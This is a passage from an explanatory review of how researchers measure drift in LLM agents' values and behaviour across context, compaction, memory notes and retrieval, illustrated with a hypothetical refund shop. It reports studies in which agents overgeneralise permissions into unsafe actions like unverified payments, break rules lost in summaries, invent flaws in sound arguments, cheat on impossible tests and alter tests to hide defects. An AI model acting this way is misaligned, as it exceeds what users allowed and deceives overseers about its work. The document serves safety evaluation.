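A reset or a transplant changes how much text the model receives as well as what the text means. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful requests in contexts padded with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 per cent to about 40, while Grok 4 Fast's fell well below its initial 80 per cent. Those models are old now and few notebooks are that long, but the 50 short items in Tallam's pilot also had a large effect. An agent with a transplanted notebook should therefore be compared with one that has an unrelated notebook of the same length and format, as well as with one that has none.

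*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of tracing a change to memory. The researchers gave agents 105 professional tasks that required choosing settings for a tool, such as how thoroughly to validate a product catalogue. The agent's memory held five or six stories from the user's private life. One version used stories that revealed a trait such as impatience, and the other used mundane stories matched in structure, length and detail. The researchers measured the share of important settings that moved to a worse value than the agent had chosen without any memory. Across eight models, this share was 0.05 to 0.12 with the mundane stories and 0.38 to 0.83 with the revealing ones. The tasks were selected to provoke the effect, so the higher figures are worst cases, but text length can't explain the gap.

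Shared vocabulary can explain part of the revealing stories' effect. A story about quickly scanning a novel, for example, may push an agent towards a setting called "quick" partly because of the word. When Dabas and colleagues moved the revealing stories to other tasks, so that they shared no words with the request or the tool's options, their excess effect over the mundane stories fell from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4, but only from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

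Every condition also needs repeated runs. Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, which should give the same result every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of its tasks across ten identical runs at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that a server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests and may send successive requests to different hardware, which slightly alters the probabilities. One different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call and then reason about a different result.

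Kang and colleagues measured this noise by running every agent twice, in separate sessions, with the same model and text. The two runs differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, and they counted a difference between models as real only if it exceeded this variation and its confidence interval excluded zero. Suppose an agent in the refund shop checks about half of 100 test claims before a reset and about half of another 100 afterwards. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point improvement could easily be chance. With 2,000 claims in each condition, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

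The model version has to stay fixed as well. Alisch and colleagues ran the model on their own hardware and identified the weights and the server software by digest, a code computed from the files, to ensure that the same model answered every test. A customer of a commercial provider can usually request a particular version but can't inspect the files. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to watch for changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, but either could spoil a comparison between tests run months apart. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes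 a similar monitor that compares a service's responses with a stored baseline. If researchers can't fix the version, it helps to alternate between the altered and unaltered agents during the same hours, so that an unannounced update affects both.

Finally, the test must leave no trace in anything the agents will read later. A refund agent that receives twenty unusual claims might write in its notebook that the shop is auditing damage claims, and then check every parcel for a month. If it posted this on the common board, the other nine agents would do the same, and the test itself would have changed the agents' behavior. Testing frozen copies avoids this as long as the copies can't write to the live board or send real messages. If copying a whole agent is impractical, the manager can switch off writing during the test, or save every store beforehand and restore it afterwards.

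## How is change measured within a single context?

A refund agent starts the day by checking every claim that comes without a photograph. By its fortieth customer, after a morning of complaints about delays, it approves one of these claims without checking it. Its weights haven't changed, and nobody has edited its notebook or the common board. But the complaints are still in its context, and they change the probabilities of its next tokens.

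*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect on single sentences by comparing the probability of an answer with and without a statement placed before the question. Some of the questions came from a survey of people's values. Statements in the context made matching answers more likely, even when the statements were false. True and false statements also raised each other's probability, so part of the effect seems to come from simply mentioning the topic.

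Text that a model writes itself has the same effect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, defined by its weights, from an instance, which is the model plus the text in its context. In two models, instances that continued from the same piece of reasoning gave more similar probability estimates than instances that had reasoned separately about the same question. Two refund agents with identical instructions could therefore make different decisions because of a sentence one of them happened to write.

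A value shift within a single context ends with the session, unless part of the conversation is saved in notes for later sessions. A single context is the easiest place to study such shifts because researchers can copy a conversation at any point and test the copy as often as they like.

### Stated and acted change

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them an activity that filled their contexts, and then asked the question again. In some activities, a second model debated with the model or tried to persuade it for up to ten rounds, on 30 moral dilemmas and on 30 requests that one model would accept and another refuse. In the others, the model read political books and documents, up to 80,000 words at a time, or researched them on the web, and then gave its position on 51 topics such as gun control.

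Each test came in two forms. For stated change, the model chose between a supporting and an opposing statement. For acted change, it had to do something that implied a position. In one task it worked at a border checkpoint, with tools for inspecting documents and for approving or denying entry, and a second model judged which view of immigration its decision expressed. These are the percentages of answers that changed:

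| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, stated | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, acted | 40.6 | 43.3 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, stated | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, acted | 40.0 | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4, stated | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4, acted | not tested | not tested | 23.3 | 24.7 |

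After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated answer more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. Interviews alone would have made GPT-5 look far less steady, although the two models' actions changed equally often. The comparison between answers and actions is somewhat loose, because some of the "actions" were only answers about what the model would decide in an official's place.

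The percentages count changes in both directions, and the net movement was smaller. Conservative books moved GPT-5's stated answers a net 7.2 points towards the conservative side, and progressive books moved them a net 1.4 points the other way.

Some answers would also have changed if the model had done nothing in between. In all six models that did both activities, acted change after web research was within five points of acted change after reading, even where stated change differed greatly between the two. This is roughly what one would expect if a good part of the acted change came from the model choosing differently on a second try. The main results have no comparison with a neutral conversation, so it's hard to say how large that part is.

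Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (*Persuasion Propagation*, 2026) did include such comparisons, but only with small models. They asked each model for its position on a controversial claim, tried to change that position, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1-nano ended on the other side in 63 to 69 per cent of trials when they used a persuasion tactic, and in 52 per cent when they used none. Llama 3.1 8B switched more often without persuasion (87 per cent) than with it. GPT-5 is probably steadier than either, but its 54.7 per cent still overstates the debate's effect by an unknown amount.

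Jeong and colleagues then gave the agents unrelated work, such as web research on how to quit smoking. Agents spent 96 seconds on it after a persuasive conversation and 61 seconds after a neutral conversation of the same form, an increase of 56 per cent. With no inserted conversation they took 83 seconds, and the increase over that baseline is only 15 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the control. The agents that changed their stated positions most readily were not reliably the ones whose work changed most, which is a reason to test actions directly rather than infer them from a questionnaire.

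*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models. Agents traded stocks with the goal of maximising profit, while news and messages pushed them to cut emissions instead. The drift score is 0 if all the money is in stocks that fit the goal and 1 if none is. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models stayed at about zero for 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when recent models took over from GPT-4o-mini, with its transcript in their contexts, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the goal.

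In a variant where the goal changed partway through, most of the models that took over recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old holdings. Interviewing them about their goal would not have revealed this failure. Confusion about the instructions may partly explain it, since GPT-5-mini did better once the prompt stated that the goal covered existing holdings. The test of takeover under pressure also used a single GPT-4o-mini transcript, so it provides little evidence of how often inherited drift would occur with other transcripts.

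A much shorter text can be enough to change a model's choices. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave models 24 everyday choices between a more and a less cautious action, sometimes after a passage about success or failure. Without a passage, Claude Opus 4.7 took the less cautious option 41 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent after passages about failure and rose to 83 per cent after passages about success. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 50 per cent to nearly zero after passages about failure, and GPT-5.6 Luna moved by 36 percentage points in each direction.

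A careful person might also double-check more after reading about defects, so these shifts aren't clearly mistakes. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tasks with one correct answer, in which the model had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Zheng and colleagues ran these tasks only on open-weight models, which are weaker than the other three models.

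### Does the change keep growing?

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds of persuasion for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' statements shifted in the first few rounds and then changed little, while their actions shifted later and kept changing as the conversation went on. If refund agents behave similarly, one might agree after five customers that delays are a serious problem but start skipping lookups only after thirty. A test after five customers would detect the change in its statements but miss the later change in its actions.

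The curve has a different shape in other experiments. When the models read books, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, up to 80,000 tokens, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), 12 models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether some code was ready for use, after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 5 earlier judgements had the same effect as 50. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked the values that models expressed over a conversation and found that they were often expressed most strongly in the first turn and more weakly afterwards. Comparing only the first and last turns would miss a shift that appeared and then disappeared in between.

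A finding in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) may explain the early flattening. At the start of a passage, a model's predictions rely on how common each word is in general. This reliance falls as coherent text accumulates, and soon levels off. Controls showed that the decline was due to the information in the text rather than its length. The finding concerns word prediction, not values, but a model could plausibly extract most of the information in a repetitive history within a few turns.

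Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that levelling off is the general pattern. At each turn t they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next tokens, q, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal in its context, p. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_t = Σ q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)],

summed over the possible tokens y. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they come apart. They describe its course with a simple recurrence:

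D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of any reminder. To estimate where the process settles, they fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next, D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t. The equilibrium is D* = −a/b, where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

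Those numbers come from a task in which the model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, academic tone) while the user kept asking for something more casual. In a second task, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but didn't keep growing. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised a judge model's ratings by 16 to 27 per cent. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B to 17.6, but the estimate for the 70B version rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

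The fitted line is weaker evidence of a pull towards equilibrium than it looks. Suppose D_t were independent noise around a fixed average μ. The expected next value would always be μ, so the expected change would be μ − D_t, a line with slope −1. Dongre and colleagues report slopes of −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43 without reminders, and the first two are about what such noise would produce. The data are evidence against fast growth, but eight turns contain only seven steps, so a slow rise could easily go undetected.

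The two papers mostly do not conflict, because they compare different things. Geng and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier answers, while Dongre and colleagues compare it with another model that has read the same conversation. If a morning of complaints made both models equally lenient, D_t would stay flat while the lookup rate fell. D_t also responds to wording as much as to decisions. Dongre and colleagues distinguish the loss of relevant context, which they study, from a departure from intended values.

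Change can also level off and still leave a large, lasting shift. For example, an agent might go from checking every claim to checking 60 per cent of them, and then stay there. The stated answers in Geng and colleagues' experiment did something like this. It is still unclear whether actions level off too, and finding out would take conversations well beyond ten rounds.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

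Compaction removes most of the context at once, so behaviour can change abruptly from one turn to the next. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds "don't act until I tell you to". The agent complies. The software then compacts the conversation into a summary that describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam and omits the user's condition. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails.

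Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this sort of thing happens in 1,323 short episodes. Each began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. A long series of harmless tasks followed, and then a request that would break the rule. The agent had to answer with a tool call, and a program checked the call itself, for instance by looking at the recipient's address. Chen ran nine rules three times each on seven models, under seven conditions. Four of the conditions concerned attacks and a defence. The other three, with 189 episodes each, give the basic result:

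| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule in the context, no compaction | 0% |
| Rule in the context, then compaction | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

After compaction, agents broke the rules less often than agents that had never received one (last row), so the results don't suggest that they had come to care less about rules. In most cases, the rule was no longer in their context. Chen checked this by having three judge models vote on whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compacted contexts. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 contexts where it survived and in 40 per cent of the 63 where it was lost.

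Two further experiments support the same explanation. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't the cause. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced this to zero. Chen also had some models continue from summaries written by others. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rules in 7 to 13 per cent of cases, while GLM broke them in 53 per cent when working from DeepSeek's. The agent still made some difference. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93 per cent of cases and Claude in 33 per cent. These figures are rough because each combination had only 15 episodes.

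The 30 per cent isn't a general rate for compaction. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, and violations fell from 28 to 7 per cent as the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Company-specific rules accounted for nearly all the increase in violations after compaction, while models usually refused to do things like disclose a customer's social security number whether or not the summary kept the rule. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which the software preserves. In the refund shop, the agents receive the supervisor's guidance as ordinary conversation each morning, so compaction can remove it.

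Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied longer and more realistic work in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, despite instructions to keep constraints when summarising. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. But when agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause rules to be dropped, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

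In a study of 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 6 per cent of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The last two kinds of instruction look most like values to an outside observer, and an agent can't recover them from its half-finished files.

A summary can also preserve an agent's current answer while changing how it responds to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares how models respond to the same new evidence after reading either individual observations or a summary of them. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had about as much influence as a few dozen observations, whether it reported 8 or 64. A refund agent whose summary mentions eight honest customers might therefore trust the next one as if there had been thirty, but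 a single question asked right after the summary would not reveal this.

### Testing copies along the way

A tester could save copies of the refund agent's conversation before the first customer and after the 5th, 10th, 20th and 40th. The tester would give each copy one test claim without a photograph, record whether the agent looks the claim up, and then discard the copy, because a second test claim would have the first in its context. Questions about good practice should go to separate copies, since an agent that has just recommended checking may check to be consistent.

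As with a transplanted notebook, the tester also needs a neutral control of the same length, here a conversation in which customers ask about opening hours and parcel sizes. Zheng and colleagues found that neutral posts about work raised a preference for remote work by 8 points, and in Temkit's experiment an even mix of earlier answers still tilted the models towards "no". So it's worth reporting results for the fresh agent, the neutral conversation and the complaints together. Suppose the agent skips the lookup on 2 per cent of test claims when fresh, 8 per cent after 40 neutral customers and 30 per cent after 40 who complain. Of the total shift of 28 points, 6 come from having a conversation of that length and 22 from the complaints.

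Plotting the 22-point difference at each length, separately for statements and actions, shows whether it appears at once, builds up or fades. The plot should combine many conversations. Two hundred copies of one morning's transcript give a precise estimate for that morning, but they all share its peculiarities, so for most purposes they count as a single observation. Twenty different transcripts with ten copies each would give a much better estimate for refund agents in general.

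Around each compaction, a design from *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) is useful. At a given decision, the researchers built four versions of the context and sampled 24 next actions from each:

- the full original conversation
- the previous summary, followed by the full text since then
- the new summary
- the previous summary alone

The second and third versions cover the same events, so any difference between them comes from the latest compaction. If the third behaves like the fourth, the new summary has lost whatever the recent conversation had added. In the shop, the tester could follow the test claim in each version with news, such as a report that three of the morning's claims were fraudulent, and see whether the agents react equally strongly.

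The last test takes the least work. The tester opens a new session with only the standing instructions and gives the agent the same claims. If the agent skips 2 per cent of the lookups again, the shift was in the earlier conversation. If it still skips 30 per cent, and the model and instructions are the same as before, the agent is reading something that remained after the conversation ended, and the first place to check is its notebook.

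## How is change measured in an agent's own memory and in what it retrieves?

A note in a refund agent's notebook affects a decision only if the agent writes it, the software retrieves it for a particular claim, and the model applies it to that claim. Each step can fail and needs its own test.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a review of memory systems, puts the steps into one formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

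y ~ f(x ⊕ R(M, q))

Here y is the agent's response, f the frozen model, x the task and everything else in the context, M the store of notes, q the software's search query, and R the retrieval rule. The sign ⊕ means joining texts together. Writing a note changes M, a new search setting changes R, and a differently worded claim changes q. The application step is f, which can't change while the weights are frozen. That step still matters because a note that did no harm on the claims that prompted it may do harm on a new kind of claim.

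### Writing too broad a rule, or applying it too broadly

Liang and colleagues studied what they call the memory trap, examining both how agents write notes to memory and how they apply them. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and, in less detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each agent first took on a harmless chore for a programmer, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. Each model went through 120 sessions, which paired 20 chores with six versions of the reply.

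The agent then started a new session with no memory, with a transcript of the chore, or with its own note. The software loaded the memory automatically, so retrieval played no part. The new task was far more serious. In one case, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about 1.2 million dollars to an account nobody had verified. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. In 200 of these tasks, anyone who inspected the situation would find a reason to ask the user before going ahead. An agent that went ahead without asking had acted unsafely. These are the rates for the 100 tasks from everyday life:

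| | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Agents with their own notes had rates on the 100 coding tasks within 9 percentage points of those in the last column. All the notes came from coding chores, so the agents had extended the permission to other kinds of tasks, such as cancelling a patient's care visit.

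Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to happen. Let S(H) be the situations in which the user's original permission applies, where H is the history of the chore, and let S(m) be the situations that the wording of the memory m covers. The agent has written too broad a rule if S(m) includes situations outside S(H), for example if "don't ask before deleting this file" becomes "don't ask before acting". It has applied a rule too broadly if it acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets, for example if its note is only about the file but it skips the confirmation for a payment.

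A transcript is an exact record of the chore, so S(m) equals S(H), and any unsafe action it causes must be a mistake of application. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 34 per cent of the everyday tasks with a transcript and 79 per cent with a written note. The writing step may not explain all of that 45-point gap, because a short note that looks like an instruction may have more influence than a long transcript even if both cover the same situations. The gap also depends on the task. In 47 of the tasks, the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions that somebody had already marked as reviewed, one of them harmful, and Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 per cent of the time with either kind of memory.

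A cleaner test would keep the note and restore only the missing condition. In the refund shop, the manager could give one copy of an agent the note "approve returning customers without a check" and another copy the note "on 3 March, while the courier's database was down, approve returning customers without a check". If the second copy checks claims in April and the first doesn't, the problem was that the original note left out the condition. If both skip the check, better notes won't be enough to fix the problem.

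In one variant, which comes closer to a change of values, the user added only "you should prioritize speed here" to the request and never mentioned confirmation. A judge model classified between 77 and 99 per cent of each Claude model's notes as stating a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to that one task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51 to 72 per cent of later episodes, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus 4.7 in 13 to 28 per cent. Without memory, neither exceeded 1 per cent. A remark about one task had become a general preference for speed over caution, and it affected tasks where the right action was the same with or without the note.

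### False criticism and cheating

The same design also changed how agents judged other people's work. Each model wrote ten notes about users who described a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam, and complained about being reassured instead of corrected. In a new session, the user asked for comments on an argument. Two judge models rated forty of these arguments as sound. Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw in about 1 per cent of the sound arguments without memory and in 60 per cent with its notes. The rate with notes was 65 per cent for Sonnet 5, 54 per cent for Fable 5 and 46 per cent for Opus 4.8.

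Somebody who asks for rigour presumably wants stricter comments, so a harsher tone would be reasonable, but calling a valid argument fallacious is an error. Extra text in the context can't explain the result by itself, because notes about users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With those notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent.

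In the experiments on cheating, agents first spent ten sessions legitimately updating out-of-date tests for correct code. They then worked on 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With its notes from the repairs, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74 per cent of runs, up from 29 per cent without them. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5, the strongest model, rose only from 18 to 19 per cent.

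Fable 5's result is less reassuring than it looks, because Liang and colleagues counted every run that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's rate of dishonesty rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Neither way of counting is quite right, since the notes also affected which runs finished. Fable 5 also invented flaws in more than half of the sound arguments, so its steadiness on one behaviour did not reliably predict its steadiness on another.

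A related experiment shows why each note, rather than each episode, should count as one observation. In 50 cases, a safeguard such as an access check was broken and its test was correct, so the agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. Opus 4.8 altered the test to hide the defect in 7 per cent of episodes after one repair session, 8 per cent after five, 41 per cent after ten and 18 per cent after fifteen. There is no obvious reason for more experience to have such an uneven effect. Each figure rests on 600 episodes but only six notes, so a single unusual note can move the rate by up to 17 points, and running more episodes can't make up for having so few notes.

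Liang and colleagues scripted the conversations and chose later tasks outside the scope of the memory, so the whole study measures what can happen rather than how often it does. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a less scripted case, similar to the refund shop. A customer-service agent that accumulated memories of its own cases came to associate refunds with high ratings, and began to offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. Over 100 simulated rounds, its behaviour was stable until a sudden collapse at round 60, so tests at the start and at round 50 would have found no change.

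### Why reading the notes isn't enough

A manager could try to prevent these changes by reading an agent's notes and deleting any rule that looks too broad. Liang and colleagues tried a version of this audit. They had a judge model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion (level 0) to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting others (level 4). The judge rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average.

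But the ratings did not reliably predict what the agents did. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions in 79 per cent of episodes, compared with 86 per cent for notes at level 4. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15 per cent of its notes about confirmation stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94 per cent of theirs. Its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions on all four sets of tasks.

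The wording matters somewhat. The users' own instructions had a median rating of level 1, so a note at level 2 may already be too broad. In another test, Liang and colleagues put a long profile of the user's hobbies into the memory file before the chore. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 per cent. So reading a notebook can reveal some dangerous notes, but it can't show that the rest are safe. Suppose a refund agent has written "approved Ms Okafor's lamp without a lookup, and she was very grateful". The note states no rule, but the agent might skip the next lookup because of it. The only way to find out is to load the note and run test claims, including some unrelated to Ms Okafor or lamps.

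### One notebook, different decisions

The software loaded every memory in these experiments. Once a notebook has grown to hundreds of notes, it usually has to select a few. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the standard method. A separate model converts each note, and each query, into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the query's embedding q with a note's embedding v by their cosine similarity,

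S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖),

and puts the k notes with the highest scores into the context. The score measures whether two texts are about similar things. It doesn't measure whether the note ought to influence the task.

As an example, suppose a refund agent's notebook contains three notes and the software retrieves only the best match. Two customers write in about broken lamps. Both have ordered before and neither attaches a photograph, so the shop's rule requires a lookup for both. The similarities might be:

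| Note | "I've ordered from you for years and this lamp arrived broken" | "This lamp arrived broken and I have no photograph" |
|---|---|---|
| Returning customers hate delays, so approve them without a check | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Two claims without photographs were false, so always check | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Lamps often break in transit | 0.55 | 0.58 |

For the first customer, the software retrieves the note about delays, and the agent approves the claim. For the second, it retrieves the note about false claims, and the agent checks the courier's records. The notebook, the search method and the model are the same in both cases. If the agent gets 40 claims a week without photographs and 10 of them mention earlier orders, it checks the courier's records for the other 30. If the shop then starts a loyalty scheme and 30 of the 40 mention earlier orders, it checks only 10. The payment logs would make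 the agent look much more lenient, although only the customers' wording had changed. A fixed set of test claims avoids this confusion if it includes several wordings of the same case.

A new note can also change behaviour by displacing another. Suppose the agent writes "customers who have ordered for years often prefer a replacement lamp", which scores 0.70 for the first customer. The software now retrieves that note instead of the one about delays, and the agent goes back to the lookup that its instructions require. The bad note is still in memory, and the software will retrieve it again when a claim matches it better than the new one, although the manager might think that the problem has gone away.

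The search method may change too. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) proposes a retriever that collects evidence about which memories were useful for which queries and uses it to rank memories in later searches. The same query to the same notebook could then return different notes in March than in January. Reproducing the agent's decisions would therefore require a copy of the retriever's records as well as the notebook.

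Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how much this step can matter. They inserted a small filter between the memory store and the model, leaving both unchanged. In OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, memories from one area of a user's life leaked into unrelated tasks at a rate of 27.0 per cent without the filter and 3.5 per cent with it. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models.

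### Testing what the model does with retrieved text

In the tool-drift experiments, Dabas and colleagues gave agents stories that revealed a user's impatience or thrift, and found that the agents chose worse settings for unrelated professional tools. Those tests placed the stories directly in the context, which isolates the application step. Dabas and colleagues also ran a version with all three steps. A simulated user mentioned the habit in a short chat, and one of three memory systems then decided for itself what to store and what to retrieve for the later task. The figures are the share of important settings that got worse:

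| | Stories in the context | Mem0 | MemPalace | SimpleMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.500 | 0.348 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.797 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.723 |

With neutral memories, the share was between 0.04 and 0.11 in all of these settings. So most of the effect remained when software chose the memories. But the simulated user had instructions to make the habit memorable, so these are again worst cases.

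The drop from the first column to the others combines at least two influences. If a memory system fails to retrieve a story, the effect should weaken. But Dabas and colleagues found that the systems often removed the personal setting when they stored a habit, so that a remark about quick meals became a general preference for speed. That should strengthen the effect, for the same reason as an overly broad note. The table doesn't show how large either influence was. A researcher could test this by putting all the text that Mem0 stored into the context, which would remove only the retrieval step.

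Other tests in the same study changed one step at a time. An added instruction to ignore irrelevant memories changed only the application step, and GPT-5.4's share of worse settings fell from 0.50 to 0.33. A filter changed only which memories reached the model. It removed all the revealing stories, which were easy to recognise because they were unrelated to the task. In 50 harder cases, which mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant ones. A filter like that would prevent some drift by withholding memories the agent needs.

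A single bad memory may be enough to change an agent's behavior. On the tasks about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of worse settings was 0.07 with neutral memories, 0.88 when a quarter of the memories revealed impatience, and 0.89 when all of them did. GPT-5.4 responded more gradually. With a model like Gemini, a record showing that nine of ten retrieved notes were harmless would give little assurance that its behavior was unaffected.

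Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The revealing stories shifted these numbers in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for example, fast or cheap. When the researchers shifted the activations back along that direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This suggests that the model treated an anecdote about the user partly as an instruction. The result comes from only one model, though, and not a recent one.

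Memory can change an agent's stated reasons even when its answer still looks sensible. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 422 questions without a single right answer, such as dilemmas about work or money, where the asker's age or occupation should make no difference. A language model labelled each step of the tested model's reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to, using four broad kinds (social, practical, protective and personal) divided into 11 subtypes. Fang and colleagues then put a fact about the user before the question and compared the sequence of labels with the one produced without that fact.

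One of their two measures, dynamic time warping, lines the two sequences up in order, allowing one step to match several. It counts the mismatches in the best alignment and divides by the length of the longer sequence:

drift = (fewest possible mismatches) / max(n, m),

where n and m are the numbers of steps. Suppose a refund agent's reasoning normally goes from preventing fraud (protective) to carrying out the lookup (practical) to preventing fraud again. With a note about the customer's age, it goes from the customer's feelings (personal) to the lookup to preventing fraud. One of the three steps doesn't match, so the drift is 1/3, although the agent looks up the parcel in both cases.

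A model's reasoning also varies from run to run, so Fang and colleagues compared the drift with that variation. Meaningless filler before the question did not significantly increase drift. A major life event, such as a bereavement, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's drift score by 78 per cent. The ten kinds of personal fact, including age, occupation and disability, had effects between these two. Their effect sizes ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations across four models and were largest in Sonnet 4.6 and the small Qwen3-4B.

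Some of this drift may come from mentioning any fact at all, because the control was only meaningless filler, whitespace or punctuation. A fact like "I own a blue bicycle" would have been a better comparison, much like the mundane stories in the tool-drift study. The score also measures distance without direction, so it can't show which values gained. DRIFTLENS seems most useful as a sensitive first test. A high score is a reason to look at what the agent does, but isn't evidence that its actions have changed. The personal fact always preceded the question, so the test covers only how the fact is applied, not whether a real memory system would have retrieved it.

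### Log what was retrieved, then replay it

To separate the three steps in a working agent, the manager needs a record of what the model received. For each claim, the software should save the query, the retrieved notes with their scores and order, and the versions of the notebook and the search method. Keeping such records is standard engineering practice. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support agent whose lasting knowledge exists only in numbered versions, which engineers evaluate before release and can roll back.

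You can't tell from the log alone which note was responsible. *When to Forget* (2026) discusses a simple way to score each memory, by the share of the tasks using it that turned out well. A memory with a score near one half may be useful for some tasks and harmful for others. It may also have no effect of its own, if the software sometimes retrieved it with good memories and sometimes with bad ones. In the shop, the note "lamps often break in transit" might appear in many wrongly approved claims only because it is often retrieved with the note about delays.

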